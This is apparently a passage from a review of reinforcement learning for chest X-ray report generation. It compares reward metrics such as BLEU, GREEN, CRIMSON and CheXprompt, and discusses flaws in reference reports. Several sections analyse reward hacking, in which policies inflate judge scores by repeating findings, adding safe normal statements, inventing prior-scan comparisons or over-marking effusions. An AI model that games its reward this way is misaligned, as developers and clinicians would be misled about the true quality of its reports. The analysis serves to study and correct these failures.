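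The starting policy probably matters more. Many of BLEU's worst failures come from comparing reports in different styles, where it scores correct paraphrases too low. A policy trained by imitation on reports from the same hospital rarely produces such paraphrases. In the earlier example, it is likely to produce either the reference sentence, "there is a small left pleural effusion", or a version that gives the wrong side or denies the effusion. BLEU-2 ranks the correct sentence first among these and the denial last. It would still score "minor fluid in the left pleural space" too low, but the policy produces that wording so rarely that the error has little effect on training.

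Two results fit this explanation. In the second of Guo and colleagues' two imitation stages, the model learns to use the classifier's disease list. When they left out that stage, CheXpert F1 after training on BLEU-4 was 0.446 instead of 0.506. Gundersen and colleagues applied the RadCliQ reward directly to Qwen3-VL, the general model they had built RadVLM from. The table compares the resulting model with RadVLM before any reinforcement learning.

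| Score | RadVLM, imitation only | Qwen3-VL, RadCliQ reward only |
|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ (lower is better) | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 | 55.8 |
| RadGraph F1 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| CheXbert micro F1 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| CheXbert macro F1 | 30.5 | 22.3 |
| GREEN | 29.1 | 25.8 |

The model trained only on the reward scored better on RadCliQ and the two components listed here, but worse on the other four scores. It improved on its own starting point, so this isn't exploitation as defined earlier. But anyone choosing by reward alone would have picked the model that was worse on GREEN and much worse at rare findings.

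A good starting policy doesn't remove the bias towards stock sentences when the image is unclear. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the reference contains "there is a small left pleural effusion" and a 60% chance that it contains "there is no left pleural effusion". Each sentence has a BLEU-2 of 0.60 against the other. Reporting the effusion scores an average of 0.76 and denying it scores 0.84, so training favours the denial. A clinician would probably want the report to mention the possible effusion.

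The KL penalty also seems to matter, at least in *REVA-PO*. The method uses a weaker penalty for reports that score above their group's average and a stronger one for those below it. The size of the adjustment depends on how uncertain the reference model was. Every three epochs, the method resets both the policy and the reference model to the best saved version. Guo and colleagues removed these features one at a time.

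| Training on BLEU-4 | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |
| Fixed KL penalty, with resets | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| Variable KL penalty, no resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| Full method | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |

Without the penalty, BLEU-4 rose while CheXpert F1 fell slightly, which looks like mild exploitation, although RadGraph F1 improved. With a fixed penalty, CheXpert F1 rose by only 0.010, less than a third of the gain from the full method, so the main result depends on more than using BLEU-4 as the reward. But Gundersen and colleagues got good results from GLEU and BERTScore with a fixed penalty about a tenth as large, so a strong penalty can't always be necessary. Their training was fairly short and may have stopped before further optimisation would do harm.

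The last explanation is that the reports improved less than their scores did. CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 and GREEN all compare a report with the same reference that BLEU and GLEU use, so a policy that learns to reproduce typical references can raise all of them. Since CheXbert scores and BLEU both agreed weakly at best with the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, BLEU-4 may agree better with CheXpert F1 than with radiologists. The most direct test would be to have radiologists compare reports from two versions of the same model, one trained on a wording score and the other on a finding score, without knowing which is which.

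## Language-model judges as scorers and as rewards

A language-model judge compares the generated report with the reference and lists or grades the differences. It can recognise "fluid around left lung" as a pleural effusion and needs no fixed list of labels, so it avoids two of the main problems with wording scores and finding scores. GREEN, the judge used most often in this research, agreed best with the ratings collected by Xu and colleagues. When used as a reward, however, it can favour long and repetitive reports.

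### How GREEN scores a report

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare two reports. The model explains the differences, counts the significant and insignificant errors in each of ReXVal's six categories, and counts the findings on which the reports agree. A short program extracts these numbers from the text and calculates

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

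The score is 0 if no findings match, and insignificant errors don't affect it.

GPT-4 produced the training labels by comparing 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Ostmeier and colleagues produced the second report of each pair in one of five ways: picking another report at random, picking the most similar one by BERTScore, removing and shuffling sentences, generating a report from the image, or altering the presence, size, severity or location of findings. None of these methods was designed to repeat sentences, so the judge had few examples from which to learn how to treat repetition.

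On ReXVal, GREEN had a τ of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error counts, slightly above RadCliQ (0.61) and ROUGE-L (0.56). The number of errors the model listed correlated more strongly, at 0.79, partly because the radiologists' ratings are also error counts, whereas GREEN depends on the matched findings too.

To test whether the ratio better matches radiologists' preferences, Ostmeier and colleagues showed two radiologists pairs of generated reports for 100 X-rays and excluded the pairs on which the radiologists disagreed. GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score in 62% of the remaining cases, compared with 57% for the error count. GREEN's 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 75%, so this test doesn't clearly show that it does better than chance. When asked directly, GPT-4 picked the preferred report in only 23% of cases, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem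 with the prompt or the handling of ties.

The small model also adds its own noise. On 10,000 held-out pairs, its score differed from the score based on GPT-4's answers by 0.08 on average. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar reports in a GRPO group.

### Why repetition and safe statements pay

Suppose a report has three matched findings and two significant errors, so its score is 3/5, or 0.60. If the policy repeats the three correct findings and the judge counts them again, the report has six matches and two errors, and its score rises to 6/8, or 0.75. The repetition tells a doctor nothing new, and both errors remain. The formula doesn't prevent this, so avoiding it depends on the judge counting each repeated finding only once.

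Correct normal statements have the same effect without repetition. If the report adds "no pneumothorax", "no rib fracture" and "normal heart size", and all three match the reference, the score is again 0.75. These statements carry some information, but they don't make up for a missed effusion.

More generally, let S be the current score and n the number of matches and errors so far. A new statement has probability p of matching and probability q of being a significant error. If it doesn't correct an existing omission, the expected change in the score is

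(p(1 − S) − qS) / (n + 1)

In the example, S is 0.60 and n is 5. Adding a routine normal statement with p = 0.8 and q = 0.05 (invented values) would raise S by 0.048 on average. In the remaining 15% of cases, the statement is neither a match nor a significant error and leaves S unchanged. The policy can therefore raise its score by adding routine statements until it runs out of safe ones. With 18 matches and the same two errors, S would be 0.90.

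GREEN also weights all significant errors equally, so missing a tension pneumothorax lowers the score as much as calling a large effusion small, if the judge classifies both errors as significant.

### Other judges

Other judges differ in what they count and where their grading comes from.

| Judge | What it does | Source of the grading |
|---|---|---|
| RadFact | Checks each statement in one report against the other report | A prompted language model |
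| CheXprompt | Counts clinical errors | GPT-4, prompted |
| FineRadScore | Corrects the report line by line and rates the severity of each correction | GPT-4 or Claude 3, prompted |
| CRIMSON | Compares abnormal findings, weighted by urgency | GPT-5.2, prompted; a local version learned from GPT-5's answers |
| MRScore | Gives one overall grade based on seven criteria | A model trained on ranked reports that GPT wrote and graded |
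| ReFINE | Gives a grade for each criterion and adds them up | A model trained on ranked reports that GPT-4 wrote and graded |

RadFact, released with the report generator MAIRA-2, calculates the share of generated statements that the reference supports (precision) and the share of reference statements that the generated report supports (recall). Repeating a supported statement can raise precision but not recall. CheXprompt gives no credit for matches, so repeating a correct finding doesn't improve the score. The judges also differ in how they treat findings that the reference doesn't mention.

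CRIMSON tries to fix GREEN's treatment of normal findings and of severity. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, ignore normal findings altogether and give each abnormal one a weight w:

- 1 if it is urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax
- 0.5 if it would change the patient's treatment but is not urgent, such as a moderate effusion
- 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording, such as an extra rib in the neck
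- 0 if it is harmless and expected for the patient's age

The judge takes the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account. For example, calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but can have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

The score is (C − F)/W, where C is the credit for matched findings, F is the total weight of false findings and W is the total weight of the findings in the reference. If this value is negative, a second formula is used instead, which keeps the score above −1. A report that lists no abnormalities scores 0, or 1 if the reference has none either.

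Suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax, a moderate effusion and an extra rib, so that W is 1.75. The table compares three reports, assuming that GREEN's judge treats omitting the extra rib as insignificant.

| Generated report | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and rib, no mention of the pneumothorax | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| The same, plus three correct normal statements | 0.83 | 0.43 |
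| Pneumothorax only | 0.50 | 0.57 |

CRIMSON puts the report with the emergency first, while GREEN puts it last. The normal statements raise GREEN but leave CRIMSON unchanged.

Its treatment of wrong details is more debatable. A matched finding with one significant mistake, such as the wrong side, earns w × w/(w + 0.5) instead of w. An effusion on the wrong side therefore keeps half its credit, and a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side keeps two thirds. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit on the grounds that the report still draws the radiologist's attention to the finding. This is reasonable when a radiologist checks every report, but much less so when reports are used unchecked.

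CRIMSON could also discourage a policy from reporting urgent findings. Suppose an X-ray shows either one abnormality of weight w or nothing. Reporting the abnormality scores 1 if it is there and −w/(1 + w) if it isn't. Leaving it out scores 0 if it is there and 1 if it isn't. Reporting therefore has the higher expected score only if the abnormality's probability is above 60% for an urgent finding (w = 1), 57% for w = 0.5, and 55% for w = 0.25. A clinician would want the opposite order, because a possible tension pneumothorax should be mentioned at a much lower probability than a possible extra rib. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON for evaluation, where this incentive matters less.

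In their tests on ReXVal's four sets of 50 reports, CRIMSON's scores correlated with the number of significant errors (τ = 0.61 to 0.71). GREEN did slightly better on two of the sets, so these results don't establish that CRIMSON is more accurate. On RadJudge, a set of 30 comparisons on which three chest radiologists agreed, CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 and GREEN in 10. But the same team wrote the comparisons, and many of them test the principles behind CRIMSON. The comparisons are still informative about GREEN, which failed all three on normal findings. CRIMSON also agreed best with three radiologists' ratings of another 100 pairs of reports.

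MRScore and ReFINE are reward models, which learn to give the better of two reports a higher score. MRScore starts from 100 points and deducts up to 30 for an inconsistent impression, 20 each for errors about organs and lesions, 10 each for clinical history and completeness, and 5 each for grammar and terminology. The maximum deduction for an incomplete report is therefore the same as for mistakes in grammar and terminology combined.

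To train ReFINE, Liu and colleagues took about 8,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR and had GPT-4 write three versions of each, with 0 to 2, 3 to 4, and 5 to 6 errors. GPT-4 also scored the versions on ReXVal's six categories. ReFINE learned to reproduce which of two versions scored higher and by how much, for each category and overall. Liu and colleagues also trained a ReFINE model on MRScore's criteria and had a radiologist check 50 of its training samples. GPT-4's grades for grammar and terminology were correct in every sample, but its grades for the description of lesions were correct in only 86%. The labels were therefore least reliable on a criterion that matters far more to a patient than grammar or terminology.

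ReFINE's scores correlated with human ratings at τ = 0.75, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement on GREEN. The comparison is uneven because ReFINE was trained to predict error counts, whereas GREEN is a ratio. The error count from GREEN's model reached 0.79 in Ostmeier and colleagues' tests.

Many of these judges were trained with the help of GPT models or run on them, so they probably share some mistakes. A developer who trains a policy on one judge and checks it with another may miss an error that both make.

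### CheXalign

Hein, Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of GREEN as a training signal in *CheXalign* (2024). They started with CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model, and sampled four reports for each of 80,000 MIMIC-CXR images. They used GREEN to score each report against the reference, then paired the highest-scoring report, labelled as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, labelled as rejected. They dropped images whose four reports all had the same score. They also built a second set of pairs with BERTScore instead of GREEN.

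They trained CheXagent on each set with DPO and four related methods:

- LC-DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two reports.
- IPO changes the loss to reduce overfitting.
- KTO needs only a good or bad label for each report, not pairs.
- ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected report to the ordinary imitation loss.

The team trained several versions with each method, varying settings such as how far the policy may move from the starting model. When they chose the DPO version with the highest GREEN score, its reports averaged 140.2 words, compared with 55.8 before training and 58.4 for the references. Most of the extra text was repetition, either word for word or paraphrased.

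To correct for this, they divided GREEN by the relative length of the report:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(words in generated report / words in reference, 1)

The table gives the average word count for the best version by each score. All these versions learned from the same pairs, which still came from plain GREEN because the team lacked the computing power to build new ones.

| Training method | Best version by GREEN | Best version by LC-GREEN |
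|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

The preferred reports in the GREEN pairs averaged 56.3 words and the rejected ones 52.7. This difference of less than four words was apparently enough for some versions to learn to write reports more than twice as long. The team did not use the judge in the training itself, and GREEN's higher scores for these versions became visible only when the team used it to choose between them. The BERTScore pairs differed in length by a similar amount, three words, but BERTScore did not tend to rise with length. One reason may be that it averages over tokens, so repeating a sentence can't raise recall and usually changes precision only slightly.

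LC-GREEN removes most of the incentive to repeat long passages. In the earlier example, repetition raised GREEN from 0.60 to 0.75. If the original report was as long as the reference and the repetition made it 50% longer, LC-GREEN would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Short repetitions can still raise the score. If three repeated statements such as "no effusion" add only six words to a 40-word report, LC-GREEN rises to 0.65. The correction applies only when a report is longer than its reference, so a model that writes short reports can add some repetition without a penalty. It also penalises correct reports that are more thorough than a terse reference.

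### GREEN and BERTScore compared

Hein and colleagues used CheXbert F1 as the held-out score, averaging the macro and micro values for 14 and 5 labels. They later repeated the DPO experiment with CheXagent-2, a newer and smaller model that writes better reports.

| Model and training method | GREEN pairs | BERTScore pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, no preference training | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent, DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
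| CheXagent, LC-DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| CheXagent, IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| CheXagent, KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent, ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2, no preference training | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | 56.4 | 55.0 |

For CheXagent, BERTScore led to higher CheXbert scores than GREEN with all five methods, so a wording score again worked better than a clinical one, at least by this measure. Hein and colleagues suggest that the policies overoptimised GREEN. The pairs don't seem to explain the gap, because the reports chosen using GREEN and BERTScore had almost the same average CheXbert score (0.648 and 0.652). Repetition can't fully explain it either, since stating a finding twice doesn't change its label.

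The results for CheXagent-2 point the other way. GREEN raised the average by 1.3 points, while BERTScore left it almost unchanged. With BERTScore, F1 fell sharply for some less common findings, from 0.284 to 0.066 for pneumonia and from 0.235 to 0.127 for consolidation, but rose from 0.720 to 0.749 for pleural effusion. With GREEN, F1 rose to 0.325 for pneumonia but fell from 0.330 to 0.255 for fractures. Most of these labels are rare enough that single values are noisy, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one for pneumonia.

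CheXagent-2 showed no clear sign of exploiting length. The version with the highest GREEN score wrote reports averaging 60.9 words, up from 46.8, but this brought them closer to the length of the references. The version with the lowest GREEN score wrote reports of similar length.

Average length can hide repetition, though. A radiologist marked correct and incorrect statements in reports on three cases. In one case, CheXagent-2 trained on the GREEN pairs wrote twice that there was no pneumothorax and twice that there was no pleural effusion. GREEN's formula favours safe normal statements like these. The CheXagent model trained on BERTScore also ruled out a pneumothorax twice in one report, so GREEN may not be the only cause.

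In the same review, GREEN did better on accuracy. In two of the three cases, the radiologist found no direct errors in the reports from the GREEN-trained models but found some in those from the BERTScore-trained models. Three cases and one reader are too few to show whether GREEN or BERTScore is the better choice. But the review contradicts the CheXbert results for CheXagent, so a larger reader study would be more useful than another automatic score.

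### Judges as online rewards

In CheXalign, GREEN scored the training reports once, before training began. Online reinforcement learning takes much more computation because the judge has to score new reports at every step. GREEN takes about 1.06 seconds per report on one A100 graphics processor in batches of four, while ROUGE takes about 0.015 seconds. Scoring the roughly 1.2 million reports in one of the training runs by Gundersen and colleagues would take about 15 days on one processor with GREEN, compared with five hours for ROUGE. *EditGRPO* (2025), which applies a version of GRPO to chest X-ray reports, mentions speed and cost as drawbacks of scores such as GREEN.

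*RadAgent* (2026) trains a system that uses software tools to interpret chest CT scans. For one part of the GRPO reward, a language model extracts the abnormal findings from the generated and reference reports, and the training code calculates an F1 score from them. Statements of normal findings earn nothing from this part. For another part, a judge grades from 1 to 5 how well the system followed a checklist and how coherent its sequence of tools was. The system could raise these two grades without writing a more accurate report.

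The clearest example of a judge as an online reward is UniRG-CXR, an 8-billion-parameter model from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (a different team from the developers of ReFINE). After imitation training, they ran GRPO in two steps. The reward in the first step combined BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. In the second step they added CheXprompt with a weight of 0.5, in the form

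1 / (number of errors + 1)

This reward is 1 for a report without errors, 0.5 for one error and 0.33 for two. Correcting the only error in a report adds 0.5, but going from five errors to four adds only 0.03. The other scores in the total can easily outweigh such a small difference, so the judge has the least influence on the reports with the most errors, which probably include many of those on the sickest patients.

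Liu and colleagues expected that the policy might overoptimise the judge. They used no KL penalty in the first step, but in the second they added one with a coefficient of 0.03 to keep the policy close to the result of the first. They also tried a setup with a language-model judge but without the two-step combined reward, and it did worse overall.

With CheXprompt in the reward, the number of errors it counted fell steadily during training, whereas in runs without it the number fluctuated with no lasting decrease. In the final comparison, CheXprompt counted four or more errors in 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma, two other report generators. But because the same judge supplied the reward, these counts can't rule out that the model learned to exploit it.

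Some evidence is independent of the reward. UniRG-CXR also improved on RaTEScore, which the reward did not include, and four radiologists compared its reports with those of three other models.

| Model | Overall rating (1 to 5) | Total errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
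| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

These ratings make severe exploitation unlikely, since a policy that had only learned to score well on CheXprompt would probably not also have the fewest errors by the radiologists' count. The ratings can't show how much CheXprompt contributed, because the models differ in many other ways and the radiologists didn't rate a version of UniRG-CXR trained without it. The main results also omit report lengths and counts of repeated sentences, which revealed the problem in CheXalign.

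## What the reference report leaves out

Even a perfect comparison with the reference report would sometimes reward the wrong report, because radiologists write about things the image can't show, don't mention everything it does show, and occasionally make mistakes.

### Invented comparisons

Radiologists often describe a finding by comparing it with an earlier scan. Suppose that, for images of a certain kind, 60% of the reference reports say "heart size is stable" and 40% say "the heart is mildly enlarged". Suppose also that a metric detects matches perfectly, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A program that sees only the current image then averages 0.6 if it always writes "heart size is stable" and 0.4 if it always writes "the heart is mildly enlarged". The higher-scoring sentence doesn't tell the doctor whether the heart is enlarged, and if this is the patient's first X-ray, the comparison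 is made up. Judges that use ReXVal's error categories can create the same incentive, because they may count a missing comparison as an error.

Reference reports very often compare the image with an earlier study. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "interval" and "again", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This figure is somewhat too high, because the search also counts phrases like "emphysematous changes", which describes a disease rather than a change over time. In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used other keywords and found mentions of earlier studies in 52.6% of the training reports. They also list other content that a program can't read from the image, including earlier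 procedures, phone calls to the treating doctor and recommendations that depend on the patient's circumstances. Pathology reports on tissue slides have the same problem.

Programs trained on reports that make comparisons with earlier reports learn to write such comparisons too. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found references to earlier reports in 43.0% of its model's output, although the model had not seen those reports.

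### Cleaning the references

The first remedy was to remove the comparisons from the reports. In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on 103 hand-edited reports to mark each word as "keep" or "remove", then applied it to 226,759 reports from MIMIC-CXR. The number of keywords fell from 259,376 to 82,074. Deleting words sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

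The researchers retrained a retrieval system on the cleaned reports and tested it on references that a radiologist and two medical students had edited by hand. The editors were told to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state, which the original sentence doesn't give. The best BERTScore rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351 and the best RadGraph F1 from 0.1083 to 0.1112. Both gains are small. The BERTScore gain is a 2.57% relative improvement, though the paper calls it absolute.

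The 2023 paper that found comparisons in 43.0% of reports also tried removing whole sentences from the training data. Invented references fell by 99.8%, but CheXpert F1 also fell by 4.0%. One likely reason is that removing a sentence like "the effusion has worsened" also removes the finding that there is an effusion. The near-total drop in invented references is less surprising because the same keyword search both cleaned the reports and counted the remaining references.

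Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rewrite report sentences to remove mentions of earlier studies, turning "new large right pneumothorax" into "large right pneumothorax". They discarded any edit that changed the sentence's CheXbert labels. The rewriting reduced the share of training reports that mention earlier studies from 52.6% to 30.5%. They then trained a model to write reports from a list of predicted diseases and the indication (the reason for the scan). By their keyword count, 15.8% of its reports contained information that could not have come from its inputs, compared with 51.8% for the system of Ramesh and colleagues. They also proposed calculating BLEU-2 and BERTScore against the cleaned references. Their model's BLEU-2 was 0.151 against these and 0.137 against the originals.

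In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove or rewrite comparisons with prior exams in about 20,000 reports. They then trained a model with DPO, using the cleaned version of each report as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Most lines in a pair were identical, so they also tried giving those lines half weight or no weight. As a baseline, they trained another model to imitate the cleaned reports.

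They scored every model against both the original and the cleaned references for 1,383 studies. The last column gives the share of reports with a major error in a separate review of 33 studies. The reviewer, a radiologist or radiology resident, did not know which model had written each report.

| Training | Lines citing earlier scans, per report | RadCliQ, original references (lower is better) | RadCliQ, cleaned references | Reports with a major error |
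|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.34 | 1.391 | 1.378 | 64% |
| Imitation of cleaned reports | 1.28 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 1.335 | 1.285 | 64% |
| DPO, identical lines at half weight | 0.28 | 1.419 | 1.362 | 85% |
| DPO, identical lines ignored | 0.39 | 1.360 | 1.316 | 70% |

The choice of references can change which model looks better. The same reports from DPO with half weight scored slightly worse than the starting model's on the original references but slightly better on the cleaned ones. The starting model also scored higher on RadGraph F1 than all three DPO models with the original references, but lower than two of them with the cleaned ones. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. However, the test may understate the effect because GPT-4 left many comparisons in the cleaned references.

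The model trained by imitation shows the problem more clearly. It had by far the best RadCliQ on both sets, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen it, yet 56% of its reports mentioned an earlier scan.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner data alone can't stop the invented comparisons and that the DPO loss is necessary, but their results don't show that imitating properly cleaned reports would fail. Their cleaned training set still had 23,169 lines with a comparison in 19,806 reports, or about 1.17 per report. The imitation model wrote 1.28 per report, so it may simply have copied its training data. DPO does have a real advantage, because it can learn from the difference between the original and edited reports even when the edit is incomplete.

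They also describe the loss of accuracy with half weight as slight. In the review, however, the number of reports with a major error rose from 21 to 28 of the 33 (64% to 85%). The sample is small, but a model isn't better if it avoids comparisons by writing worse reports.

Removing comparisons has another drawback, because a program needs to make valid ones when it has an earlier scan. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) left the comparisons in and gave the model the missing information, including up to two earlier studies where available. The model partly learned to make comparisons only when it had something to compare with. When they tested it without any of this context, 10.7% of its findings sections and 25.8% of its impressions contained words such as "new", "stable" or "worsening", compared with 22.9% and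 43.8% for a model trained on images alone.

*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, without changing its weights. The adjustment is calculated from pairs of reports with and without comparisons to earlier scans, and a developer can switch it off when an earlier scan is available. On MIMIC-CXR, the estimated probability of an invented comparison fell by only 20%, from 0.237 to 0.189, but CheXpert macro F1 rose from 0.224 to 0.321, whereas deleting whole sentences reduced accuracy.

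Some scores, such as the Temporal-F1 used in *CCD* (2025), directly measure whether a report correctly describes worsening or improvement since an earlier scan. Such a score makes sense as a reward only if the program receives that scan, because otherwise it rewards lucky guesses.

### Findings that nobody mentions

A report that doesn't mention an effusion does not rule one out. Radiologists rule out some conditions explicitly and don't mention others, and their choice depends partly on why the doctor ordered the scan. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in MIMIC-CXR, looking only at reports in which a condition was either ruled out or not mentioned. When the scan was ordered to check for a pneumothorax, 42.7% of these reports ruled it out explicitly, compared with 9.1% when it was not. The figures were 25.0% and 8.9% for pneumonia, and 14.0% and 0.3% for fractures.

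A program that doesn't receive the indication has to guess which absent conditions to mention. Nguyen and colleagues proposed Negative F1, which applies the usual F1 formula to conditions that a report explicitly rules out. On the five conditions most often ruled out, a version of their system that retrieves sentences using the indication scored 0.156, compared with 0.102 for the best earlier system. Both scores are low, possibly because the test reports rule out only 0.255 conditions on average, compared with 0.485 in the training reports. A program that learned to rule out conditions as often as the training reports do would mention too many.

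Scores differ in how they treat a finding that only one of the two reports rules out. The last row of the table describes the training labels in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025), in which a generated sentence is marked correct only if it follows from a sentence in the reference.

| Score | Only the generated report says "no fracture" | Only the reference says "no fracture" |
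|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1, positive labels | no effect | no effect |
| Negative F1 | counts as a false statement | counts as a miss |
| RadGraph F1 | lowers precision | lowers recall |
| Sentence labels | the sentence is wrong | no effect |

If the patient has no fracture, a generated report that says so is correct even when the reference report doesn't mention fractures. Three of the four methods still penalise the program in that case.

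### Vosoughi and colleagues' checklist experiment

In October 2026, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, tested how much the treatment of unmentioned findings matters. They trained a model to fill in checklists, not to write reports, but its reward had to deal with the same gaps. Their system has two steps:

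1. A checklist model looks at one frontal chest X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings, marking each as present or absent and adding details such as the side. It may leave findings out, and it never sees the sentence under test.
2. A checking model reads the checklist and one sentence from a report, such as "No pleural effusion", and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence. It never sees the image.

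The checklist receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label taken from the patient's report, and 0 otherwise. GRPO updates only the checklist model.

A checker that accepts every sentence could look accurate if most sentences are true. To prevent this, Vosoughi and colleagues tested each sentence on a matched pair of X-rays, whose labels agree on 11 findings and differ on the one in the sentence. The checker should accept the sentence for one X-ray and reject it for the other. They measured

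Y = share of true sentences accepted + share of false sentences rejected − 1

where "true" means that the sentence agrees with the label. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100%. They also counted false alarms, which are rejections of true sentences.

The results are averages over three trained models. The table covers 273 pairs from patients not used in training or development, and it shows changes in percentage points. The rule-based check uses only the "present" and "absent" marks. MedGemma is a medical language model that was not used in training.

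| Checker | Y before training | Gain in Y | Change in false alarms | Upper 95% bound on that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 3.3% | +12.6 | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| MedGemma | 2.2% | +11.8 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| Checker used in training | 4.0% | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.2 |

Y rose clearly under both checkers that were not used in training. But the protocol also required the upper bound on the rise in false alarms to be no more than 5 points, and the results met this condition only under the rule-based checker. On the 237 development pairs, they did not meet it under either checker. Y also started very low, and after training it was still only about 14% to 16% under these two checkers.

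The checker that supplied the reward measured the smallest gain, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had learned to exploit it. This is partly because the checker received a different kind of checklist during training. A program had put the findings in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned one as absent, so the model lost nothing by leaving out an absent finding. In the main test, the checkers received checklists with the omissions left in. The three trained models listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 findings, compared with 10.4 before training.

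Vosoughi and colleagues then converted the saved checklists to the training format and reran the checkers on them. On the development pairs, the gain in Y rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points for the training checker but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 for MedGemma. Neither change is statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them is clearer, at 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). In an analysis planned later, the difference was 7.7 points on the new patients. Most of the difference came from the added absences, not the order of the findings.

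The checking models disagreed about whether a finding that the checklist doesn't mention should count as absent. Vosoughi and colleagues tested eight of them on true negative statements about such findings. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1.0% of the statements, the training checker 64.0%, MedGemma 79.0% and Phi-4-mini 97.0%. A policy trained with Gemma-3-4B as its checker would have to state every absence, while one trained with Phi-4-mini could omit them all.

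Entering the missing findings as absent made the models more consistent. All except Gemma-3-4B then accepted at least 97% of the true statements that a finding was absent, but they also accepted 90% to 98% of the false ones, where the finding was labelled present. When the team subtracted up to 0.25 from the reward for unmentioned findings, the models listed all 12, but there was no detectable further gain in Y.

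Two other results show that the model may earn more reward without reading images much better. In an early version, any badly formatted checklist earned 0, and the model learned the format while the findings it marked barely changed. In the final version, the model detected 67% of pleural effusions, up from 7%, but also marked an effusion in 47% of images labelled as having none, up from 1%.

The main limitation is that software extracted all the labels from reports, and no radiologist checked them against the images. A checklist that correctly included a finding the report had missed would count as wrong. The data also came from a single collection, and a second checklist model trained in the same way ended up listing only one finding. The experiment is good evidence that the treatment of unmentioned findings changes the measured benefit of training, but weak evidence that the model got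 better at reading X-rays. Vosoughi and colleagues recommend that developers state how they treat unmentioned findings, and report results under more than one convention when the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Errors and disagreement among clinicians

References can also be wrong. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* compared the first reports on 169 children treated for pneumonia or a related infection with a second reading. The second reader judged 6 of the 46 X-rays first reported as normal to be abnormal (13%), and 14 of the 123 first reported as abnormal to be normal (11.4%). The second reader disagreed with 1 of 48 reports of lobar changes, which affect a whole section of the lung, but with 21 of 43 reports of patchy ones. The second reader could also be mistaken, so these figures measure disagreement more reliably than error.

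Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* found that radiologists and clinicians agreed on whether an X-ray was normal in 87.9% of readings. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only 0.592 here, which implies chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. For lung cavities, agreement was 82.1% but kappa was 0.308.

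Radiologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung CT scans twice, and each radiologist's two readings differed on 11 to 21 of the scans. A program could therefore lose reward for disagreeing with a report that the same radiologist might have written differently on another day.

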